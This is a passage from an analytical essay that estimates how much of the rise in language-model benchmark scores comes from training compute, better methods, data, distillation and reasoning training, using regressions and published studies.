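With enough models, researchers can separate some of these influences statistically. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They corrected the scores for guessing and fitted

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} C + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon$$

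The left side is the log-odds of the corrected score $y$. The term $\delta_t$ is a separate constant for each of three release periods, so progress shared by all developers doesn't count as an effect of compute. The term $\nu_j$ likewise separates lasting differences between developers from the effect of compute. Ten major developers each have their own constant, and the rest share three constants according to the average size of their models. The residual $\varepsilon$ is specific to each model.

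The fitted $\beta_c$ for MMLU-Pro is 0.79, with a standard error of 0.19. In the earlier example of an S-curve between 25% and 95% with a steepest slope of 12 points, the log-odds rose by 0.69 per tenfold increase in compute. If GPQA Diamond followed that S-curve with MMLU-Pro's steepness, its steepest slope would be 0.79 × 70 / 4, or about 14 points. The two benchmarks needn't be equally steep, but the comparison suggests that Epoch AI's figure is an ordinary size for a test of this kind.

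$\beta_c$ averages 0.79 but differs greatly between small and large models. When Mertens and colleagues split the 122 models from major developers at the median training compute and fitted each half separately, $\beta_c$ was 1.10 in the lower half and 0.47 in the upper half. On the same S-curve, those values would give steepest slopes of about 19 and 8 points. The difference in $\beta_c$ is more than twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

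One possible reason is that compute really does help less at larger scales, even in log-odds. Another is measurement error. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't usually disclose how much compute they used to train their largest models, so Mertens and colleagues used estimates from LifeArchitect.ai for 16 models and warn that these are very uncertain. Errors concentrated among large models would flatten the upper half. When they left out those 16 models, compute remained the main driver of progress among the highest-scoring models. They excluded reasoning models from the main analysis because they had no figures for the compute these models use while answering.

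The 809 models in the sample are also not fully independent. Much of the sample comes from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, where people often upload fine-tuned versions of someone else's base model. Mertens and colleagues found training-data sizes for 211 base models, which account for 770 leaderboard entries. Fine-tuned versions of the same base model share almost all of their compute, so they provide very little evidence about how compute affects accuracy. The standard errors allow for similarity between models from the same developer, but this corrects for only part of the overlap.

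Compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45% among models from the major developers. Differences between individual models remain large after the regression accounts for developer and period. Among the major developers, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. That gap is wider than the range from 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to the training compute of Llama 3.1-405B. With so much variation, a chart of 14 models can show almost any slope.

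### The best score at each level of compute

Some of those differences reflect failed or specialised models, which matter little to a developer who wants to know what a compute budget can achieve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* therefore fits the upper edge of the scores instead of their average, estimating the accuracy that 98% of models fall below at each level of pretraining compute. An S-curve in the logarithm of compute describes this edge well. The curve reaches 42.4% at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on the version of GPQA used by the Open LLM Leaderboard.

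The 98% mark avoids giving too much weight to a single suspicious result. The paper's example is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2-1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, that scored 83% on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The next-best model with the same base scored 36%. If the line were drawn through the highest score at each level, the 83% would set the estimate of what a billion parameters can achieve. The maximum also tends to rise with the number of attempts, so popular base models would look better because more people had fine-tuned them.

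The upper edge rises with compute more consistently than the scores of base models, because a larger base model from one developer often scores lower than a smaller one from another. Post-training added relatively little to base models' scores on the leaderboard's GPQA, but a lot in mathematics and instruction following. Differences in post-training may therefore distort the GPQA slope less than the MATH Level 5 slope, which would fit with the larger scatter Denain found for MATH Level 5.

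*Prescriptive Scaling* also fits Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond scores for models with known compute. A more flexible curve looks much like the S-curve, so there's no sign that the S-shape is too simple for this benchmark. But average models may not improve at the same rate as the upper edge. They will improve more slowly if the gap between typical and excellent models widens with compute.

### Several benchmarks in place of compute

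In all these studies, compute is a poor common scale because some developers get more performance from the same amount of it than others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) replaces compute with a measure of general capability. Ruan and colleagues describe David Owen's earlier *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) as fitting compute directly to benchmark scores across several model families, despite possible differences in their efficiency.

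Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation between models. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%. The first is roughly an average of all the tests, the second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third emphasises mainly programming. A model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others, so a few numbers can summarise all of its scores.

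They then linked the factors to compute on one side and to new tasks on the other. With a single factor, the two equations are

$$S = \theta_f \log_{10} C + \nu_f \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{A}{1-A} = \beta S + \alpha$$

Here $S$ is the model's capability and $A$ is its accuracy on the new task. For a model in family $f$, $\theta_f$ is the capability gained from each tenfold increase in compute, and $\nu_f$ sets the height of the family's line. The constants $\beta$ and $\alpha$ depend on the task and are the same for every family. Two models from different developers with the same capability should therefore get the same score on the new task, even if one took ten times as much compute to train.

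Ruan and colleagues also use the first equation to compare model families, by calculating how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match a given model. Suppose that Llama 2's capability, in invented units, is $2(\log_{10} C - 23)$, where $C$ is training compute in FLOP. A model from another family with a capability of 2 then matches a Llama 2 model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If its developer used only 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the training was five times as compute-efficient as Llama 2's.

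They tested the second equation by fitting it to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2-7B (8.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP) and predicting the scores of 30 larger ones. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, which earlier researchers had both called emergent. Accuracy followed smooth S-curves, and the capability factors predicted it much better than training compute did. On two arithmetic tasks, too many of the smaller models already had nearly perfect scores, so the researchers lowered the compute limit to a quarter of its original value and removed a related mathematics test from the inputs.

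They also published their formulas in May 2024 and later checked them on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1-405B. The predictions for the emergent tasks remained accurate. This is stronger evidence than a fit to existing models, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to suit results that didn't exist yet. In a separate test, they used results from models no stronger than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, which require a series of actions.

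These predictions require the new model's scores on other benchmarks, so they can be made only after the model is trained. They show that scores on different benchmarks are correlated, which is useful to a tester who wants to save money, but a developer can't use them to predict how much ten times more compute would raise accuracy. For that, the developer needs $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ for its own family, and most families have only three to five model sizes from which to estimate them.

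Within families, Ruan and colleagues found that the first factor rose in a nearly straight line with log compute, with $R^2$ (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) above 0.9. An $R^2$ that high is easy to get with a handful of models in a rising sequence. Meta's three GPQA scores for Llama 3 give an $R^2$ of 0.94, despite the apparent slowdown between the two larger models. The stronger evidence is that capability rose with compute in so many families, including some trained mainly on code or on many languages.

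Microsoft's Phi family appeared unusually efficient. Ruan and colleagues suspect this is because their figures leave out the compute used to generate Phi's training data with other models. The same problem may affect the 809-model regression, in which Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft uses compute 60 times as efficiently as small developers. They count the use of teacher models as part of a developer's technology, which is reasonable for comparing companies, but someone reproducing a Phi model from scratch would still need to obtain the teacher's output.

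### Compute as a cause

Released models don't directly show the causal effect of training compute on accuracy, because no developer builds the same model again with ten times the compute and nothing else changed. Epoch AI's line instead compares models from different companies, such as DBRX and Nemotron-4 340B.

Fitting a separate constant for each developer and period helps isolate the effect of compute, but it can't account for decisions that vary between models from the same developer. A developer may reserve its best data and most careful post-training for its flagship, which would make compute look more effective than it is. Or it may use the flagship to teach its smaller models, as Meta did, which would make compute look less effective. Compute estimates based on parameter and token counts don't capture either practice.

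Ruan and colleagues' equations show how the slope across all models can differ from the slope within every family. Suppose that accuracy rises by 10 points per tenfold increase in compute in each of two families, and that one family scores 10 points higher at any given level of compute. If the better family trained models at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and the other at 10<sup>24</sup>, a line through both would rise by 20 points. If the compute levels were swapped, the line would be flat. DeepSeek's position in Epoch AI's table resembles the second case, because including its two efficient models at the low end of compute cuts the slope from 9.1 to 3.9.

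The controlled experiments in small models make it very likely that compute causes part of the rise, and the gains within Meta's families suggest that this continues on GPQA up to at least 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The size of the effect is much less certain. Slopes from about 4 to 15 points are defensible, depending on which models and scores are compared.

Which slope to use depends on the purpose. A forecast of the next large model's score should include the effect of the better data and methods that usually come with a larger budget, so a line through successive releases may predict well even if compute explains only part of the gain. A developer deciding whether to use ten times as much compute on an unchanged recipe needs the causal slope, which includes only the gain from compute itself. If that gain is 8 points, the mean of Meta's two pairs, the 12-point line would overestimate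 it by half.

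## Comparison over time: more compute or better methods

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond after about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training. Eleven months later, DeepSeek-V2 scored 42% after about 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a twentieth as much, so more compute can't explain the gain. Researchers credit such gains to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods or data that give the same performance for less training compute. Scores have risen quickly since 2023, and a developer who hopes to continue that rise by buying more chips needs to know how much of it came from compute.

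### Models with similar compute

Epoch AI's table contains several pairs in which the later model used about as much compute as the earlier one, or less:

| Earlier model | Later model | Months apart | Later model's compute, relative to earlier | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 33% | DeepSeek-V2, 42% | 11 | 5% | +9 |
| GPT-4, 33% | Nemotron-4 340B, 42% | 12 | 86% | +9 |
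| Qwen1.5 72B, 29% | DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 43% | 4 | 100% | +14 |
| Llama 3-70B, 38% | Llama 3.1-70B, 45% | 3 | 100% | +7 |
| Llama 2-70B, 25% | Llama 3-8B, 30% | 9 | 89% | +5 |
| Llama 2-70B, 25% | DeepSeek LLM 67B, 21% | 6 | 99% | −4 |

The difference between two scores near 40% has a standard error of up to five points, so only the 14-point gain is clear on its own. The comparison between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 is still informative because, even if the two models were equally good, DeepSeek-V2 used a twentieth of the compute, or an eighth if GPT-4's true figure is at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

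The two Llama models look like the cleanest comparison, since they have the same developer, size and listed compute. But the table doesn't show how the later model's compute was calculated, and the models ran on different hosts. Meta's use of the 405B flagship in post-training may also account for some of the seven points, without adding to the smaller model's listed compute.

Mathematics scores rose much faster. Three models in the table with MATH Level 5 scores used 7.8 or 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Llama 3-70B got 22% in April 2024, Llama 3.1-70B got 39% in July, and Qwen2.5-72B got 58% in September. At Epoch AI's slope of 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, gaining those 36 points through compute alone would take about 130 times as much.

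Pairs of models are easy to cherry-pick, so this estimate uses all 14 models above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A least-squares fit of GPQA Diamond accuracy to compute and release date gives a gain of 13 points a year at fixed compute, with a standard error of about 5. Without GPT-4, the remaining models span less than six months and the estimate rises to 28 points a year, with a standard error of about 9. Methods clearly improved, but the table has too few models to determine how fast.

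### A rough yearly account

The yearly gain is steadier when measured over a longer period. Accuracy rose from 33% for GPT-4, which OpenAI first released in March 2023, to 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, first released in September 2026. That is a rise of 63 points in three and a half years, or about 18 points a year.

Suppose that the compute behind the best models grew fivefold each year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite growth of 4.1 times a year for notable models, so this is a plausible rate for the leaders. At Epoch AI's slope, compute would then have added

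$$12 \times \log_{10} 5 \approx 8.4$$

points a year, which leaves 9.7 for everything else. To gain 9.7 points from compute alone, a developer would need 10<sup>9.7/12</sup>, or about 6.4 times as much. So the other improvements worked as if they had multiplied compute by 6.4 each year. The product of actual compute and such a multiplier is called effective compute.

The result depends heavily on the slope:

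| Accuracy slope | Points a year from compute | Points a year from everything else | Equivalent yearly multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | 15.3 | 6,600 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 12.5 | 36 |
| 12 | 8.4 | 9.7 | 6.4 |
| 15 | 10.5 | 7.6 | 3.2 |

A lower slope raises the multiplier because compute then explains fewer of the points gained, and each remaining point would take more compute to match. The yearly multiplier of 6,600 implied by a slope of 4 is hard to believe, which is evidence against a slope that low for the whole period.

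The different test setups matter least. Epoch AI tested GPT-4 and Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6 Astra, but prompts and settings change scores by only a few points, which is small compared with the 63-point difference between the two models. Uneven growth in compute matters more. If compute grew fivefold a year for three and a half years, it increased by a factor of 280, which is worth 29 points at a slope of 12 points per tenfold increase. If the true factor was 30, compute contributed only 18 points. The slope probably includes some progress in methods, which inflates compute's share. Some of the rest of the gain comes from reasoning training and longer answers, which raise accuracy without adding to pretraining compute.

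The account also treats a percentage point gained at 90% as equal to one gained at 50%. On the log-odds scale, with chance at 25% and a ceiling of 100%, the rise from 33% to 96.3% is 5.1 units. A 280-fold increase in compute is 2.4 tenfold steps. The earlier S-curve and Mertens and colleagues' regression give a steepness of 0.69 to 0.79 units per step, so compute accounts for 1.7 to 1.9 units, or somewhat more than a third of the rise. A lower ceiling would reduce the share further. A fair guess is that compute accounts for between a third and a half of the rise on GPQA Diamond.

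### A decade of language modelling

Most estimates of algorithmic progress work the same way as this account. Researchers work out how much improvement the growth in compute should have produced, then attribute the rest to methods. Economists measure technical progress similarly, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain. Both approaches share a weakness, since anything the researchers fail to measure ends up in the remainder.

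Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this to more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, WikiText and Penn Treebank. They added a term for progress over time to a scaling law for loss. The compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That makes a yearly multiplier of

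$$2^{12/8} \approx 2.8$$

with an interval from 1.8 to 5.3. They also concluded that growth in compute had contributed more to performance than better algorithms had.

Their data measure how well models predict text, so they leave out gains from post-training, which can improve a model's answers to science questions without reducing its pretraining loss. At a slope of 12, a multiplier near 3 would add 5 or 6 points a year on GPQA Diamond, well below the 9.7 in the account above. Post-training presumably accounts for some of the difference.

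### Putting every benchmark on one scale

A single benchmark covers only a few years of progress before models master it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. Their formula for the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

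$C_m$ is the model's capability, not its compute, and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. If the two are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise with capability.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3. GPT-4, with a fitted capability of 1.6, should score 23% on it, and GPT-5, with a fitted capability of 2.65, should score 88%. The fitted values come from running this calculation in reverse. A program starts with the known scores and searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that reproduce them with the smallest squared errors.

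Researchers can compare two models that weren't tested on the same benchmark. If an old model and an intermediate one both have scores on an easy benchmark, and the intermediate one and a new one both have scores on a hard benchmark, the intermediate model links the other two. The reliability of these links depends on how many models the benchmarks have in common, so the researchers dropped every model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

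The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, because adding 1 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, with a more readable scale, as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

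The formula doesn't account for guessing, which gets 25% on GPQA Diamond. It also reduces each model to one number, but Claude models, for example, do better at coding and worse on images than that number predicts. Even so, using other anchor benchmarks or replacing the S-curve with a straight line gives similar results.

Since neither dates nor compute enter the fit, researchers can compare the capabilities with both afterwards. The best models gained 0.55 units a year, about the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To split this gain, Ho and colleagues assumed

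$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b$$

where $F_m$ is training compute, $k$ is the benefit of compute and $b$ is the quality of the model's methods. They estimated $k$ from three generations of Llama, because the models within each generation share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168, so ten times more compute adds about 0.39 units. With $k$ fixed, they could calculate $b$ for every other model. Among leading models it rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a yearly multiplier of

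$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

On these figures, methods supplied about 0.3 of the 0.55 units and compute the other 0.25, so each accounted for about half of the gain. To produce 0.25 units, compute would have to grow about 4.4 times a year, which is close to the rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite.

The sixfold estimate has a very wide range, from 1 to 50, mainly because $k$ is uncertain. Like the accuracy slope in the yearly account, $k$ is in the exponent's denominator. The Llama 2 generation has a $k$ of 0.20, which implies a multiplier of about 4, while Llama 3.1 has a $k$ of 0.12, which implies about 20. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but can't explain it, since as far as they know Meta did not distil the smaller models. Meta's use of the flagship model in post-training may be the cause, since it would lower $k$ by raising the smaller models' scores.

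Other ways of fitting the same data don't settle the question. Estimating $k$ from all models with known compute gives 0.22, which lowers the yearly multiplier to 2.7. That $k$ is probably too high, because it also captures some progress in methods. A regression on compute and release date gives a multiplier of about 20, but it has trouble separating the effects of the two because compute grew over time.

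### Catching up with an existing level

A more direct method is to pick a level of capability and measure how much less compute later models needed to reach it. Ho and colleagues did this using capability bands 0.3 units wide. They started with the first model in each band, kept only later models that used less compute than any before them in that band, and fitted a trend. The reductions in compute ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold per year, with a median of about 10-fold.

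The estimate varies widely even between neighbouring bands. The compute needed for a capability between 1.3 and 1.6 fell 300-fold a year, but for 1.4 to 1.7 it fell only 10-fold, although the two bands overlap by two thirds. A single pair of models can distort the estimate even more. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute. The same rate over a full year would reduce compute by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or more than 200 million.

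The same approach applied to Artificial Analysis's index of ten benchmarks, for models from 2023 to 2025, gives a median reduction of 16-fold a year in the compute needed to reach a given level, and a weighted average near 60-fold. These figures probably overstate how much methods improved. The first model to reach a level often uses more compute than necessary, because its developer was racing to get there. Selecting the lowest compute figure at each date also selects figures that are too low by mistake.

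| Estimate | Data | Yearly reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, with $k$ from Llama models | 38 benchmarks, leading models | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct comparison | Models at the same capability | Median 10-fold (2 to 400) |

The estimates also measure different kinds of progress. Catch-up progress determines how soon a smaller company can train a model as good as today's best. Frontier progress determines how much better the best model would become if its developer kept compute fixed and improved everything else. Catching up is easier, because followers know that the goal is reachable and can often learn from the model that reached it first. A catch-up rate of 16-fold or 60-fold therefore can't be used to forecast the highest score.

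### Small models that learn from large ones

Distillation is the most direct way to learn from an existing model. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns only from the token that came next in the text. A student model can instead learn from the probabilities its teacher gave to every possible next token. If a sentence could continue with "acid" or "base", the text contains only one of them, but the teacher's probabilities show how likely each was. The student gets more information from each token, so it can reach a given level of performance with less text and less compute. A developer without access to those probabilities can still train on the teacher's written answers.

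A distilled model can improve quickly. Google distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and in Epoch AI's tests, the May 2024 version of Flash scored 41%, four points below the February version of Pro. The September version of Flash scored 49%, higher than the February version of Pro, but a new version of Pro had reached 58% by then.

Distillation can make progress in methods look much faster than it is. Suppose one developer uses 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train a teacher and then 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> to train a student that performs equally well on a benchmark. On a chart of training compute, the amount needed for that score appears to fall 50-fold. But the student couldn't have been made without the teacher, and training both took 2% more compute than training the teacher alone. A developer trying to exceed every existing model has no better teacher to copy, unless it has built one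 privately.

Ho and colleagues excluded known distilled models from their main estimate. Including them changed the yearly multiplier only from 6 to 5. This is weak evidence that distillation matters little, because developers often don't disclose distillation or the amount of synthetic text they used. Ho and colleagues think even a leading model such as OpenAI's o3 might have learned partly from GPT-4.5, in which case both estimates included distilled models.

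### Methods that work better at large scale

Using a yearly multiplier means assuming that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by reversing past changes one at a time in a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The individual savings multiplied together came to a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the changes needed only 7.9 times less compute than the older design. Some changes evidently fix the same problem, so their savings don't multiply.

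Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better methods made training less than 100 times more efficient at small scale, even with generous allowances for data and other innovations they didn't test. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues examined methods whose advantage grows with compute.

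The main one was the transformer, the design behind current language models, which replaced an older kind of network called the LSTM. They trained both kinds at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the transformer's loss above the floor fell faster as compute grew. If the two losses follow $a\,C^{-\alpha}$ for the LSTM and $a'\,C^{-\alpha'}$ for the transformer, with $C$ again standing for compute, the transformer needs less compute by a factor of

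$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{a'}\right)^{1/\alpha'} C^{\,1-\alpha/\alpha'}$$

When $\alpha'$ is larger than $\alpha$, this factor rises with $C$. In the experiments it was 7.9 at a high loss and 29 at a lower one. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, it reaches 352. Switching from Kaplan's recipe for dividing compute to Chinchilla's also saves more compute in larger runs, and it contributed a factor of 3.7. Improvements that help equally at every scale contributed a factor of 2.6. The three factors multiply to about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

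The extrapolation is very long. The fits start at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, a million times below the 2023 budget, and the effect of a small error in either exponent grows with every tenfold increase in compute. The LSTMs may also have scaled badly because few people have worked on scaling them. The factor of 352 is therefore a rough guess. It is more certain that the transformer's advantage grew within the tested range and that the small changes had only modest effects.

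The measured rate of progress depends on the reference model. If otherwise identical transformers are trained with more and more compute over time, their efficiency relative to LSTMs seems to grow by about 63% a year, because larger runs exploit the transformer's advantage more fully. Their efficiency doesn't grow at all relative to earlier transformers. An estimate of algorithmic progress can therefore partly measure growth in compute, even when the method hasn't changed.

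*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the problem with two formulas for capability. In the usual one, capability is $A \times T$, where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute, so doubling either one doubles capability. In the other, it is

$$\min(A, T) \times T$$

With $A = 10$ and $T = 5$, capability is 25. Doubling $A$ changes nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Doubling $T$ raises capability to 100.

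When a new training recipe gains more from added compute than an old one, there is no single answer to how much progress came from compute. Suppose both recipes start from the same score, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 6 points with the old recipe and 12 with the new one. After two tenfold increases, the old recipe has gained 12 points and the new one 24. Compute alone accounts for 12 of those 24 points. The other 12 required both the new recipe and the extra compute, so they could be credited to either.

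Gundlach and colleagues infer that algorithmic progress may slow if compute stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts their finding but offers another explanation. Researchers may have discovered methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that work at a fixed budget, and past data can't show how many they would find.

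### Better data

The word "algorithmic" is also misleading if much of the progress came from better training text. Beren's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* objects to the term for this reason. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also says most of the measured efficiency gains may come from data quality and a few scale-dependent changes.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, describes a small-scale experiment that separates the effect of better models from that of better data. It combined model recipes from GPT-2 in 2019 to the recent OLMo 2 with datasets from the same period. The oldest dataset had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest draw on the whole web, and their makers train classifiers to pick out text that improves a model. On the simplest reading of the results, which the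 piece itself calls naive, better data accounts for most of the progress. Small-scale results would also miss any change to the model that helps mainly at large scale, as the transformer did.

Other measurements suggest a smaller effect. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of training data at 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. The study also claims a tenfold gain for its own new dataset. Data could matter more for a test as specialised as GPQA Diamond than these general figures suggest, since a model can't recall a fact that wasn't in its training text.

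*The data black hole at the center of AI* attributes the short lag between downloadable models and the best closed ones, only about four months, to the importance of data. A competitor can collect a model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but can't see its design or training settings. If design and settings were the main source of progress, catching up should take longer. The argument is plausible but not decisive, because researchers also publish their methods and move between companies.

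### What individual developers know

Some methods never spread. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a leading company may keep its data and techniques secret, which would slow everyone else's progress. The regression by Mertens and colleagues, which separates such private advantages from shared progress, also converts a difference in log-odds into an equivalent amount of compute with

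$$M = 10^{\delta/\beta_c}$$

where $\delta$ is the gain between two periods at fixed compute and $\beta_c$ is again the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. Between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, $\delta$ was 0.692. Dividing by 0.789 gives a multiplier of 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so this is roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the estimate from text prediction. On MATH Level 5 the multiplier was 11, in keeping with the fast gains in Epoch AI's table.

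That yearly rate is an average over the whole window and a poor guide to any particular year. The middle period already had a gain of 0.702, so the regression shows no shared progress between the middle and last periods, although with standard errors of 0.13 to 0.18, a modest gain could have gone undetected.

Mertens and colleagues also broke down the progress of the top non-reasoning models on MMLU-Pro. Llama 2-70B, the best model in their first period, scored 30.2% after correction for guessing, and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%.

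| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress in methods | +0.7 |
| Developer's own advantage | +0.3 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

The parts don't sum exactly because of rounding. Compute alone accounts for more than the whole gain, and Mertens and colleagues conclude that it explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, much more than the third to a half in the GPQA Diamond account.

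The choice of endpoints explains much of the difference. The breakdown assumes that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, nearly 5,000 times as much as Llama 2-70B, but OpenAI hasn't published a figure. If the estimate is ten times too high, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to 2.1. Llama 2-70B is also a weak starting point, because GPT-4 was already available and had used about 26 times as much compute. Starting from GPT-4's compute would reduce the contribution to about 1.8. The breakdown also leaves out reasoning models. When Mertens and colleagues included ten of them, compute mattered less at the frontier but remained the largest factor.

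The result reverses for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro after correction for guessing fell 50-fold from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared methods and the developers' own advantages contributed about equally to the drop. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original, so its listed compute excludes the larger model's training, which produced most of Minitron's abilities.

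## Reasoning training and longer answers: compute spent after pretraining

After pretraining, a reasoning model is trained further, usually through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before it answers. Its score therefore also depends on the compute used for this further training and for each answer, and the usual pretraining figures include neither.

GPQA Diamond scores jumped when these models arrived. In Epoch AI's runs, the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o both scored 49%, while o1-preview, released that September, scored 70% with the same prompt and temperature. Each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the 21-point gap is almost six times its standard error. The smaller models also differ by 21 points, with GPT-4o mini at 40% and o1-mini at 61%.

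At a slope of 12 points per tenfold increase, a gain of 21 points would take 10<sup>21/12</sup>, or about 56, times as much training compute. But Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) estimates that the early reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts.

### How reinforcement learning produces a reasoning model

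This kind of reinforcement learning needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or coding tasks with tests. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical setup. The model gets 48 mathematics problems at a time and makes 16 attempts at each, with up to 12,288 tokens for thinking and 2,048 for the solution. A program then gives each attempt a reward $r_i$ of +1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. Training subtracts the average reward for the same problem:

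$$\text{advantage}_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is −0.5, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.5. Training adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. If all 16 attempts are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model must therefore solve some of the problems before this training begins, which is one reason developers start from a pretrained model.

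Reinforcement learning does not require anyone to write out the reasoning. If attempts that check a result or try a second method succeed more often, training makes both behaviors more common, and both use more tokens. Very long attempts made training unstable, so Khatri and colleagues had to cut them off. For o1, OpenAI combined reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on examples of reasoning.

Longer answers take more inference compute, the computation a trained model spends on producing an answer. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so

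$$C_{\text{answer}} \approx 2 \times N \times T$$

where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, including the reasoning. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP and a 20,000-token answer takes 4 × 10<sup>15</sup>. Sixteen runs of GPQA Diamond at the longer length would take 1.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, about a millionth of a training run of 10<sup>25</sup>. Inference compute is therefore negligible for someone running the test, but not for a company with many users. After 2.5 billion such answers, it would equal the training run.

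### The pretraining equivalent of o1

To put a size on the gain from reasoning, Epoch AI asked how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fitted an S-curve $f$ to the pretraining compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models. It then read the curve backwards, from o1's score to the compute at which an ordinary GPT model should reach that score, and divided by GPT-4o's compute:

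$$\text{equivalent gain} = \frac{f^{-1}(A_{\text{reasoning}})}{C_{\text{base}}}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that GPT-4o took 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train and the curve reaches o1's score at 3.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The equivalent gain is then the ratio of the two, 9, which is roughly what Epoch AI found on GPQA Diamond for o1 at its high effort setting.

That is much less than the factor of 56 above, and the difference comes from the curve. On a straight line with slope $s$, a gain of $g$ points is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10<sup>$g/s$</sup>. For a gain of 21 points:

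| Slope (points per tenfold increase) | Equivalent increase in pretraining compute |
|---|---|
| 8 | 420-fold |
| 12 | 56-fold |
| 15 | 25-fold |
| 22 | 9-fold |

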